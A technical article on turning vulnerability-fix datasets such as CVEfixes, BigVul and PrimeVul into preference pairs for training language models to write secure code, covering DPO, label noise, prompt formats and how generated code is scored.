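# Vulnerability-fix corpora as secure-versus-insecure preference pairs

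## Background: security fixes and preference training

A vulnerability-fix corpus pairs vulnerable functions with the same functions after a programmer has fixed them. Open-source projects keep both versions in their public histories, and researchers have gathered them into datasets such as CVEfixes, BigVul and PrimeVul. Much of the early interest was in training programs to detect vulnerabilities. The same pairs also look usable as preference data, from which a language model might learn to write more secure code.

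Language models still need such training. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, gave 32 models 119 programming tasks, each with a security trap that the task description did not mention. Among the newest flagship models, the share of single attempts that worked as intended but failed the security test ranged from 13% (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro). Every model family had narrowed the gap between working and secure code over time on at least one measure, but none had closed it.

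### A vulnerability and its repair

The C function below, invented for illustration, copies a piece of text into a field with room for 32 characters.

```c
struct item { char label[32]; };

int set_label(struct item *it, const char *src, size_t len)
{
    memcpy(it->label, src, len);
    it->label[len] = '\0';
    return 0;
}
```

Nothing here checks that the text fits. If an outsider controls the input and sends 500 characters, the first 32 land in the field and the other 468 overwrite whatever memory comes next. The program may simply crash. It may also do something worse: as MITRE's *CWE-787* entry explains, an attacker can sometimes overwrite the addresses that tell the program where to go next, and so make it run code of the attacker's choosing. The repair takes two lines:

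```diff
 int set_label(struct item *it, const char *src, size_t len)
 {
+    if (len >= sizeof(it->label))
+        return -1;
     memcpy(it->label, src, len);
     it->label[len] = '\0';
     return 0;
 }
```

The test is "greater than or equal" because the function needs room to write a terminating zero after the text.

The second listing is a diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions of a file that marks added lines with a plus sign and removed lines with a minus sign. Programmers save their work in commits, each of which records a set of changes with an author, a date and usually a short message. Version-control software such as Git can show any commit as a diff against the previous version. A fix commit is one that somebody has listed as repairing a vulnerability. The versions of `set_label` before and after the fix make up a fix pair.

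Two numbering systems help people find such commits. A CVE identifier names one known vulnerability in one product, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that somebody can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A CWE number names a type of weakness rather than a flaw in a particular product. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that maintains the CWE list, defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. The bug in `set_label` belongs to CWE-787, out-of-bounds write, which ranks fifth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025); SQL injection, CWE-89, ranks second.

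The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists every CVE and used to aim to add details to each, such as severity scores and the products affected. But submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the staff fell further behind even though they added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Since 15 April 2026, they have added details only to records that meet certain priority criteria (NIST, 2026). Anyone who builds a corpus on those details will find them missing from many recent records.

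### From imitation to preference

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. This product is tiny for an answer as long as a code function, so people work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

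Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers by minimizing the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over example prompts $x$ and answers $y$. For secure coding, the answer would be the repaired function. SFT does not use the vulnerable version, and it weights every token of the repaired function equally. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) identifies this equal weighting as the weakness of ordinary fine-tuning for security, because a token in the lines that fix the vulnerability counts no more than a brace.

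Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, had two stages. Developers first trained a reward model on people's comparisons to predict which answers people would like. They then trained the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one stage is enough.

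Their argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. In that model the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is a numerical reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Next comes a known result about the penalised problem. The best possible model is the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the probability of each answer multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

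$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can afford to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another. Putting the remainder into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

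$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") answer, and $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") one. $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the amounts by which training has changed the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, respectively. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset of such triples. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. $\beta$ is a positive number, and larger values keep the trained model closer to the reference model.

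Take $\beta = 0.1$ and some made-up log-probabilities for the two versions of `set_label`.

| | Fixed code ($y_w$) | Vulnerable code ($y_l$) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −42 | −40 |
| Model after some training | −40 | −45 |
| Change ($\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$) | +2 | −5 |

The reference model is about seven times as likely to write the vulnerable version as the fixed one, since $e^2 \approx 7.4$. At the first step the model in training is identical to the reference, so both changes are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. After some training the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 - (-5)) = 0.7$, which gives $\sigma(0.7) = 0.668$ and a loss of 0.403. Each pair's gradient is weighted by the probability of the wrong order under the model's implied rewards, and for this pair that weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.332.

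The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Suppose the fixed code's log-probability had dropped to −44 and the vulnerable code's to −49. The changes would be −2 and −9, and the loss would again be 0.403, even though the model would be less likely than at the start to write the fixed function.

### Fix pairs as preference data

*PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) frames secure coding as a preference-learning problem, with a prompt, a preferred answer that contains the repaired code and a rejected answer that contains the vulnerable code. A fix pair seems to supply both answers but not the prompt, since the fixed function can serve as the preferred answer and the old one as the rejected answer. The label comes from a maintainer who knew the project and had a reason to change the code, which makes them better qualified than most paid annotators.

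A commit does not come with a programming task to use as the prompt, so somebody has to write one, or have a model write one, such as "store a text of a given length in the item's label field". The source of the answers is a less obvious mismatch. Rafailov and colleagues draw both answers from the language model itself and then ask people to compare them, whereas human programmers wrote both halves of a fix pair, in a style the model might never produce. When the answers come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference model, which for fix pairs means a round of SFT on the repaired functions. Xu and colleagues avoid the mismatch by having the target model write both the vulnerable code and the repair.

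Using fix pairs this way rests on three assumptions, and the small example is enough to show how each can fail.

The old version must be insecure. `set_label` is dangerous only if some caller can pass it a length of 32 or more. If every caller in the project already checks the length, the function has a weakness in MITRE's sense but no vulnerability. Nobody can tell from the function alone whether the callers do this.

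The new version must be secure. If the programmer had typed `>` instead of `>=` in the repair, the terminating zero of a text of exactly 32 characters would still be written one byte past the end of the field. The pair would then train the model to prefer code that still has an overflow, only a smaller one.

The security fix must also be the difference between the two versions. Programmers often include unrelated edits with a fix. If the same commit had renamed a variable and changed the error codes, the loss would reward those edits along with the bounds check, because it uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The loss doesn't depend on why an answer was chosen, so swapping the two versions by mistake would train the model towards the bug.

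Both papers that favour synthetic pairs, which are written by a model, criticise mined ones. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* calls data from public repositories noisy and narrow in the weaknesses it covers, and Xu and colleagues call it scarce. Both papers were proposing an alternative, so their criticisms deserve somewhat less weight. Synthetic pairs also rely on the second assumption. In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, 37.4% of GPT-4o's supposedly secure answers still had security problems, and 12.7% did after a round of corrections.

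### Scoring the code that models write

Researchers test whether the training worked by having the model write new programs and checking them for weaknesses. The easiest way to check them is with a static analyser, which examines code without running it. CodeQL and Semgrep work on many languages, and Bandit works on Python. The score is the share of generated programs for which the analyser raises no alert, usually for one CWE at a time.

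Static analysis is quick and repeatable, but it can be badly wrong. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an early test of GitHub Copilot's code on the SecurityEval benchmark, in which CodeQL found the target weakness in 18.46% of the samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows how such misses happen, using a CodeQL rule that detects careless checks of web addresses by looking for certain string operations, such as Python's `startswith`. The rule misses insecure programs that differ only slightly from the ones it catches, and it flags a secure program.

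Analysers are good at finding dangerous code, such as a database query built by concatenating user input. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Buffer overflows like the one in `set_label` are a partial exception, since they are among the flaws that analyser developers target most. Even so, in a survey of 246 security analysers, only 11.8% came with a claim to have found at least one exploitable vulnerability (*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

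In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) attacked programs that analysers had passed. Of 1,355 Python files from three security datasets, 654 raised no alert from Bandit or Semgrep. A language model proposed weaknesses in these clean files, wrote attacks and ran them in isolated containers. The attacks succeeded against 83 files, or 12.7%. Neither analyser raised an alert in the whole collection for weak random-number generators (CWE-338) or for password hashes that require too little computation (CWE-916). The 12.7% rate does not transfer to ordinary code, because one dataset of deliberately risky scenarios supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses, and the same small model both proposed and confirmed them. The rate could also be too low for these files, since those in which the model proposed no weakness were not attacked.

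However good its rules are, an analyser can also give a perfect security score to code that does nothing, such as an empty function. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* reports a related problem in training. When the preference loss covered only the security-related tokens, models drifted towards incoherent code that would not parse, which analysers can count as secure. Testing functionality on a separate benchmark does not fully solve the problem. As Peng and colleagues note, the usual benchmarks ask for algorithms and seldom involve files, processes or user data, so a model can do well on both scores without ever writing a program that is both useful and secure.

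Their own benchmark, CWEval, therefore runs two sets of tests on the same program. Ordinary tests alone would not do, because a vulnerable and a secure version typically behave identically on normal input, as *DualGauge* (2025) observes. Both versions of `set_label` store a ten-character label correctly. A security test would send 500 characters, with the program compiled so that any write outside the field triggers a report. With $n$ attempts at each task, of which $b_i$ pass both kinds of test on task $i$, the combined score is

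$$\text{func-sec@}k = \mathbb{E}_i\left[1 - \binom{n-b_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right],$$

the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is both working and secure, averaged over the tasks. For a single attempt it is simply $b_i/n$. If 80 of 100 attempts work and 55 of those are also secure, the model scores 0.80 for function and 0.55 for the two together. The difference, 0.25, is the gap that Santos de Moura and colleagues measured.

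Tests that attack the running program give the strongest evidence, but someone has to write them for each kind of flaw, so they cover few kinds. Their results can also mislead when read alone. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark whose tasks require a server to accept connections from outside its container, a setting that analysers flag. If the generated server does not accept outside connections, the attacks cannot reach it, and the attack rate falls even though the code is no safer.

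The same paper rules out scoring code with the analysers used to guide its writing, because that would be circular. The same problem affects some training data. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* used CodeQL and Bandit to help correct its synthetic pairs and also names them as its tools for measuring security, so a model trained on those pairs could score well by learning what the two tools accept. Mined pairs are less exposed to this problem because their labels come from a maintainer's decision to change the code, but they lose that advantage if the corpus builder uses an analyser to choose which pairs to keep.

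## From a vulnerability record to a training pair

Vulnerability databases describe flaws in words and contain no code. To build a fix pair, researchers usually follow a link from a CVE record to a commit, then extract the old and new versions of a function from the project's history. Some search the commits directly instead of starting from the records.

### Following the link from a CVE record

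*CVEfixes* (Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen, 2021) automated every step from vulnerability record to function. Suppose `set_label`, the C function with the missing length check, belonged to a real project and its flaw had a CVE number. The tool would handle it as follows.

1. It downloads every record in the NVD, going back to 2002, and discards those with no link to a fix.
2. It reads the link, which gives the address of a repository and a hash, a string of characters that identifies one commit. More than 80% of the links lead to GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket, and 98% of those to GitHub. The tool ignores the others, most of which point to older hosting services or to projects' own servers. It also loses any repository that its owner has since deleted or moved.
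3. It makes a temporary copy of the repository and looks up the commit. For each file that the commit changed, it saves the full text before and after, along with the diff.
4. It finds the functions that changed in each file and saves them too, with a flag for "before" or "after".

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found, in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, that most of the large corpora then assign labels by a simple rule. The old version of every changed function counts as vulnerable, and the new version counts as safe, as do the functions that the commit left unchanged. The rule is applied without anyone reading the code, so if the commit that repaired `set_label` also changed two callers to handle the new return value of −1, the old versions of all three functions would be labelled vulnerable, though only one had the bug. Manual checks show that such mistakes are common.

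CVEfixes stores the two versions of a function as separate rows, so the user has to join them. A query along these lines would do it:

```sql
SELECT a.code AS chosen, b.code AS rejected
FROM method_change b
JOIN method_change a
  ON a.file_change_id = b.file_change_id
 AND a.name = b.name
WHERE b.before_change = True
  AND a.before_change = False
  AND a.code <> b.code;
```

Matching by name loses the pair if the fix renamed the function. C++ also allows several functions to share a name, and the query would match each old one with each new one. Matching on the full signature (the name plus the parameters) would prevent that, but it would lose every fix that adds a parameter, such as one that makes `set_label` take the size of the field from its caller.

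### What the main corpora contain

BigVul is the oldest of the three corpora researchers use most in this area. Fan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, built it from CVE entries from 2002 to 2019 and published it as a CSV file. It covers 3,754 vulnerabilities, all in C or C++ projects. Some large projects needed their own search method. The CVE records for Chrome, for example, link to release announcements rather than to code, so Fan and colleagues took the bug numbers from the announcements and searched for matching commits in a GitHub copy of Chrome.

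The extra work on Chrome gave it a large share of BigVul, 4,932 of the 11,823 vulnerable functions. Chrome, Linux and Android together supply 70%, so the training examples mostly reflect the coding habits of three very large projects. Some Chrome entries lack a CVE or CWE number because they were matched by bug number, so anyone who selects pairs by type of weakness will miss them.

CVEfixes is broader. Its first release covered 27 programming languages and 5,365 CVEs published up to June 2021. *CVEfixes Dataset* (Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen, 2024) describes the current release, which runs to 23 July 2024 and has 11,873 CVEs. It is a relational database with linked tables for CVEs, commits, files and functions. The most frequent weakness in the first release was cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which an attacker gets a web page to run the attacker's script. It accounted for 635 CVEs, compared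 with 408 for the general category of memory-buffer errors. Another 358 had no usable type, because the NVD had filed them under "other" or lacked the information to classify them.

The number of functions in CVEfixes is a poor measure of the number of repairs. In the first release, a content management system called GeniXCMS supplied 14,235 of the 50,322 function records, more than three times as many as Linux. It was not among the top ten projects for either CVEs or fix commits, and the tenth project by fix commits had only 43, so GeniXCMS must average more than 300 function records per fix commit. That is too many for a vulnerability repair. Somebody probably saved a whole new version of the program in one commit, and the CVE record links to it. A builder who samples pairs at random from CVEfixes would draw heavily on commits like these, so it makes sense to limit the number of pairs per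 commit.

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul by pooling the security commits from four earlier corpora, BigVul, CVEfixes, CrossVul and DiverseVul. They left out Devign, a popular set of C functions, because many of its commits were unrelated to security. They then removed duplicates and labelled functions more strictly, counting one as vulnerable only if the commit changed no other function or if the NVD's description points to it. This left 6,968 vulnerable functions in C and C++.

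Only 5,480 of these are paired with a fixed version. Some have no fixed version because the patch deleted the function. Ding and colleagues also kept only pairs in which the two versions share at least 80% of their text, to make a hard test for vulnerability detectors. This filter removes repairs in which a programmer rewrote much of the function, so preference data built from these pairs will lack them. They sorted the commits by date and put the oldest 80% in the training set, which has 4,354 pairs. The validation set has 562 pairs and the test set has 564.

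| | BigVul | CVEfixes (2024 release) | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | CVE entries and project release pages | NVD records | Four earlier corpora |
| Languages | C, C++ | Many (27 in the first release) | C, C++ |
| Projects | 348 | 4,249 | 755 |
| Fix commits | 4,432 | 12,107 | 6,827 |
| CWE types | 91 | 272 | 140 |
| Functions | 11,823 vulnerable, 253,096 other | 138,974 changed | 6,968 vulnerable, 228,800 other |
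| Ready-made pairs | Up to 11,823 | None; the user joins them | 5,480 |

Vulnerability-fix corpora overlap because they draw on the same CVE records, so merging them yields fewer distinct examples than the sum of their sizes. *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2024) combined the C and C++ commits from BigVul, CVEfixes and a collection of Android fixes. Removing duplicates reduced the total from 7,230 commits to 4,900. Because of this overlap, a model trained on BigVul and tested on PrimeVul may well be tested on some functions it was trained on.

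### Searching commits directly

Many projects fix security bugs without requesting a CVE number. To find these fixes, He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, searched more than 145 million commits from public GitHub projects. They used the results to train models with a method they call SafeCoder.

He and colleagues first used a lightweight filter that searched commit messages for keywords, with a separate list for each type of weakness. It rejected commits that changed more than 40 lines or more than two files, on the assumption that large commits usually contain other work. About 150,000 commits passed. They then ran the static analyser CodeQL on the whole repository before and after each commit. They accepted a commit as a fix if CodeQL reported at least one weakness of the given type before it and none after it.

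CodeQL could analyse only about 25,000 of the 150,000, mostly because the others depended on libraries that it could not find. Of those 25,000, 1,211 (4.9%) passed the test. Two types of weakness dominated, so He and colleagues removed some of those examples, along with a few that CodeQL had probably misjudged. They finished with 465 examples, including ten that they had added separately because the null-pointer bugs from GitHub were too similar. The search itself yielded about one example for every 320,000 commits.

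The CodeQL check gives some evidence, which a CVE link does not, that each pair had a recognisable weakness before the fix and not after it. It also narrows the selection. Analysers often fail to detect missing checks in code, so many real repairs fail the test. A good repair also fails if the project has another weakness of the same type elsewhere, because the second scan must find none. The test applies to the repository rather than to the function, so if an accepted commit changed two functions, both became training pairs, even if CodeQL had flagged only one.

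He and colleagues also used CodeQL to score the code their trained models wrote. Their pairs therefore have the circularity problem that mined data can otherwise avoid, even though the test tasks differed from the training examples.

The 465 examples cover 23 types of weakness in six languages (counting C and C++ as one) and differ considerably from BigVul's. Python, JavaScript and Ruby supply 341 of them, and C and C++ only 53. Several types have hardly any examples, and CWE-732, which covers incorrect access permissions on files and other resources, has just one. In training, He and colleagues duplicated examples from rare combinations of language and weakness until each combination had at least 20, or 40 for general-purpose models. A model might therefore see the one permissions fix dozens of times and learn it well, but it may not learn the general principle.

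In an earlier paper from the same group, *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) instead inspected commits by hand to build a small, clean training set for their SVEN method. The commits came from BigVul, CrossVul and VUDENC, a Python collection built by searching GitHub for security-related words in commit messages. The researchers looked for nine types of weakness, all on MITRE's top-25 list.

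Some of the commits that He and Vechev rejected had nothing to do with security. One renamed a directory, but VUDENC listed it as a fix for a path traversal bug, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder, because its message contained words such as "path" and "fix". Other commits mixed a real fix with refactoring, which restructures code without changing its behaviour. He and Vechev also rejected some genuine fixes that were useful only within their own project. One of these fixed an out-of-bounds read in the network tool tcpdump by calling a macro that only tcpdump has. A vulnerability detector could still learn from that pair, but a model that writes code for other projects would learn to call a macro that does not exist in them.

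They kept 803 pairs, 380 in Python and 423 in C or C++. A quarter of the pairs fix SQL injection, in functions that average 18 lines. The pairs that fix out-of-bounds writes, the weakness in `set_label`, have functions that average 199 lines. The hand-checked set therefore combines short Python functions with long C functions, and a result for the whole set may not hold for both groups.

He, Vero and colleagues added these 803 pairs to their own 465, for a total of 1,268. Their set is much smaller than CVEfixes, which has 138,974 changed functions, largely because the pairs were checked.

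### The missing prompt

A fix commit contains the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code, but no prompt that would produce them. The commit message and the CVE description are both poor prompts, because a message such as "fix overflow in set_label" refers to code that already exists, and the CVE description describes the flaw. Dataset builders can instead use the beginning of the function as the prompt, ask for a repair, or have a model write a description of the task.

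With a code prefix, the model continues a function that somebody has begun. For `set_label` the training example would look like this:

```text
PROMPT
struct item { char label[32]; };

int set_label(struct item *it, const char *src, size_t len)
{

CHOSEN                                REJECTED
    if (len >= sizeof(it->label))         memcpy(it->label, src, len);
        return -1;                        it->label[len] = '\0';
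    memcpy(it->label, src, len);          return 0;
    it->label[len] = '\0';            }
    return 0;
}
```

He and Vechev trained SVEN on code completion, which this format reproduces. The format needs no extra text and matches how people use autocomplete in an editor. However, the prompt has to stop before the two versions diverge, which in `set_label` happens right after the opening brace. If the first change comes a hundred lines down, the builder can stop the prompt at the signature, but then the model has to write a hundred lines that are the same in both answers. Stopping just before the change puts the difference at the start of the answer but makes the prompt long. If the fix changes the signature itself, the two versions have almost no common beginning.

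A repair request puts the vulnerable code in the prompt:

```text
PROMPT
Fix the security flaw in this C function.

int set_label(struct item *it, const char *src, size_t len)
{
    memcpy(it->label, src, len);
    it->label[len] = '\0';
    return 0;
}

CHOSEN                                REJECTED
the function with the length check    the same function, unchanged
```

This format is the easiest to produce because the same sentence works for every pair. But the rejected answer is an exact copy of part of the prompt, so a model could reduce its loss a good deal just by learning not to copy the function, whatever it writes instead. A better rejected answer would be a failed repair, which a fix commit does not contain.

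A task description reads like something that a user might type:

```text
PROMPT
Write a C function that stores a text of a given length
in an item's label field.

CHOSEN                                REJECTED
the function with the length check    the function without it
```

Jingxuan He, Mark Vero and colleagues had GPT-4 write the descriptions for SafeCoder. They showed it both versions of the code as "Snippet 1" and "Snippet 2", without saying which was secure, and asked for at most two sentences that could prompt either one. They told it to name the programming language and leave out anything specific to security. The descriptions average 24 tokens.

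The description should leave out security. If it said "and reject text that is too long", the vulnerable function would fail to do what the prompt asked, and the model would learn to follow instructions rather than to add the check without a reminder. But short descriptions also leave out other details. One of SafeCoder's pairs has the prompt "Write a Python function that generates an RSA key", and the secure version differs only in using a key of 2,048 bits instead of 1,024. Both answers define a function called `handle` that accepts arbitrary arguments, because the original project needed one. Few people given that prompt would write such a function, and a model probably wouldn't either, so the preference training compares two answers that the model was unlikely to give.

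Only the code prefix and the task description train a model to write code. He and Vechev similarly distinguish their task from program repair. Repair starts with a complete program already known to be unsafe, while their method acts on code that does not exist yet. Every probability in the DPO loss depends on the prompt, so training in the repair format raises the probability of the length check when the prompt contains a function without one and a request to fix it. The loss has no term for the probability of the check when a user only asks for a function that stores a label. Some of the learning may carry over, but a model could also become good at repairing `set_label` and still leave out the check when it first writes the function.

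Ready-made datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and training data, do not necessarily solve the problem. *Dataset Card for "bigvul"* describes an unofficial copy of BigVul with columns for the function before and after the commit, the commit message and a vulnerability label. Somebody who wants preference pairs from it must still write the prompts. They should also select rows by label first, since most of the 217,007 rows are presumably functions that no fix changed, as in the original corpus, and an unchanged function cannot form a pair. CyberNative's Code_Vulnerability_Security_DPO, a popular set in preference format, appears to be synthetic. If so, results from training on it are not evidence about mined pairs, even though both have the same format.

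### How much code to include

Builders must also decide how much code each example should contain. Li and colleagues extracted examples from their 4,900 commits at four levels: whole changed files, functions containing changed lines, the nearest blocks around those lines (such as a loop or an `if` statement), and the changed lines alone.

| Unit | Examples from 4,900 commits | What the `set_label` pair would contain |
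|---|---|---|
| File | 14,622 | Everything in the source file, before and after |
| Function | 32,244 | The function, without the definition of `struct item` |
| Block | 79,464 | The body of the function |
| Line | 1,240,407 | The two added lines, with nothing to reject |

Li and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the repaired code, so they did not need a rejected answer. Single lines are a poor choice for preference training because many security fixes, like the one in `set_label`, only add code, which leaves the vulnerable side of the pair empty.

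Fix commits tend to be large. On average, each of the 4,900 commits changed about 253 lines and between six and seven functions. A few enormous commits probably raise these averages, but SafeCoder's limit of 40 lines still looks strict by comparison. It excludes large repairs as well as unrelated changes.

Functions are the usual compromise, but they leave out context that matters for security. The pair for `set_label` doesn't show that the label field has room for 32 characters, because the definition of `struct item` is outside the function. The repair works anyway because it uses `sizeof`. If the programmer had written `if (len >= 32)`, a model could learn that 32 is a safe length in general, because nothing in the pair explains the number. Using whole files doesn't always supply the missing context. C programmers often put struct definitions in a separate header file, and a corpus of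 changed files omits the header if the commit didn't change it. It also omits callers in unchanged files, which may already check the length.

One of SVEN's own pairs has a similar gap. It comes from a Python function that turns a user's text into part of a web page, and the repair passes the text through `markupsafe.escape`, which makes any scripts in it harmless. A Python program has to import `markupsafe` before using it, normally at the top of the file, but the pair contains only the function, so the model learns to make the call without seeing the import. A short task description has no natural place for imports and definitions, but in the code-prefix format the builder can put them in the prompt, where they are context and not part of either answer. The `struct item` line in the first listing above is one such definition.

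Longer examples also take more memory and training time. In a whole file, thousands of lines that are the same on both sides may surround a two-line repair. Even in SafeCoder's small functions, which average 367 tokens, only about 9% of the tokens are in the changed part.

### The supply of new records

Corpora need new repairs, partly because the old ones may already be in models' pretraining data. The number of recorded vulnerabilities is still growing. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that submissions in early 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period a year earlier.

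The Hacker News (2026) reports that under the NVD's April 2026 criteria, staff prioritize three groups of vulnerabilities: those that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as exploited in real attacks, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical. They aim to handle the first group within one working day. All other new records receive the status "Not Scheduled". SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that unprocessed records from before 1 March 2026 also get this status. As a result, much of the backlog since early 2024 may never get its details.

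This is a limited problem for training pairs. The records stay in the database, and the details that SiliconANGLE lists as missing are severity scores and product data, which a pair doesn't require. A pair does need the link to the fix commit, but a record can have one without any further work by the NVD's staff. The CWE types are more of a worry, because CVEfixes takes them from the NVD, and builders use them to choose which weaknesses to train on and to balance the examples. If fewer records have a type, builders will have to classify more of the pairs themselves. This will probably affect small open-source projects most, since their software is less likely to meet any of the three criteria.

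Other sources can fill some of the gap. *MoreFixes* (Akhoundali, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same storage format as CVEfixes but combines the NVD with GitHub's database of security advisories. Its June 2026 release, which runs to 2 June, covers 33,573 CVEs from 7,621 projects, with 40,802 fix commits. It has nearly three times as many CVEs as the 2024 release of CVEfixes, partly because a program searches each project's history for the likely fix. Links found this way are inferred, whereas a link in a CVE record usually comes from somebody who knew about the repair. The larger corpus therefore has an additional source of error, besides the possibility that the changed functions were not vulnerable.

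## Functions wrongly marked as vulnerable

Most corpora mark a function as vulnerable if a fix commit changed it. In the `set_label` example, this marks both callers as vulnerable, so a preference pair built from either one would have secure code as its rejected answer.

### One commit, four pairs

According to NVD's *CVE-2019-11922*, versions of Facebook's Zstandard compression library before 1.3.8 had a race condition that let an attacker write outside the output buffer if that buffer was smaller than the recommended size. The listed fix, commit 3e5cdf1, changes four functions, and BigVul marks all four as vulnerable. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) had an AI agent build the library as it was before and after the commit and attack both versions. They found the defect in only one function, `ZSTD_buildCTable`, and the commit only added debug logging to the other three.

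When all the codes of one kind in the compressed data are the same, zstd can store a single byte instead of a whole table. `ZSTD_buildCTable` writes that byte to the output buffer, and the old version did not check whether the buffer had any room left. In simplified form, the repair looks like this:

```diff
 case set_rle:             /* all codes are the same */
+    if (dstCapacity == 0)
+        return ERROR(dstSize_tooSmall);
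     *op = codeTable[0];   /* write one byte to the output */
```

This is much the same mistake as in `set_label`, and it doesn't involve timing. But the CVE is classified as CWE-362, race condition, so a builder who selects pairs by type would put this one in the wrong category.

To trigger the bug, the agent compressed 40 records, chosen so that zstd would take the single-byte route just as a 192-byte output buffer filled up. It compiled the library with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports writes outside allocated memory. The old version wrote one byte past the end of the buffer, and the new version returned an error. Without the sanitizer, the old version would have seemed to work, because the stray byte lands in whatever memory comes next. The agent's first attempt had raised a false alarm, because its own test program made the bad write without running any of zstd's code.

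`ZSTD_compressSequences_internal` calls the faulty function, so it appears in the sanitizer's report as a caller. It ran 12 times on each version, including three passes through the disputed line, and caused no fault itself. `ZSTD_encodeSequences` and `ZSTD_encodeSequences_body` also ran but do not appear in the report.

A builder who trusts BigVul's labels would get four preference pairs from this commit:

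| Function | What the chosen answer adds | What the pair would teach |
|---|---|---|
| `ZSTD_buildCTable` | A check for room in the buffer | Check a buffer's capacity before writing to it |
| `ZSTD_compressSequences_internal` | Debug logging | Add logging; the missing check is in a function that both versions call |
| `ZSTD_encodeSequences` | Debug logging | Add logging to code that played no part in the fault |
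| `ZSTD_encodeSequences_body` | Debug logging | The same again |

The logging lines use `DEBUGLOG`, a zstd-specific macro, so a model that learned to add them to other projects would write code that does not compile. For the same reason, He and Vechev rejected a real tcpdump fix. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the first training step, so three quarters of this commit's weight would go to logging.

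Wrong labels would harm supervised fine-tuning less than DPO. Supervised fine-tuning trains only on the new versions, and a function with some extra logging is still acceptable code. DPO also lowers the probability of the version without logging relative to the version with it, although both are acceptable.

### What reviewers found

*DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives the lowest published estimate of label accuracy for BigVul as a whole, 25%. The researchers read 50 functions marked vulnerable in their own corpus, also called DiverseVul, and 50 from a merged set of BigVul, CVEfixes and CrossVul. They compared the code before and after each commit with the CVE description and the developers' discussions. The labels were right for 60% of the DiverseVul functions and 36% of the merged set, where accuracy was 51.7% for CVEfixes, 47.8% for CrossVul and 25% for BigVul. Half of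 the sampled BigVul functions were unrelated to the vulnerability. In 6% of the merged sample, the commit had changed only the function's white space, so a preference pair made from it could teach a model only about formatting.

Ding and colleagues used the same method to check 50 functions from each of several other sets, in most cases with three reviewers and a majority vote. In SVEN, which He and Vechev had checked by hand, 94% of the labels were right. In Devign, only 24% were. People had reviewed Devign's commits too, but they often misjudged whether a commit concerned security, and Devign then marked every function in an accepted commit as vulnerable.

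The largest manually reviewed samples come from *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024). Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 100 functions from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. They worked independently, agreed on 82% of the functions and settled the rest by discussion. They judged 39 of the functions from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul to be vulnerable.

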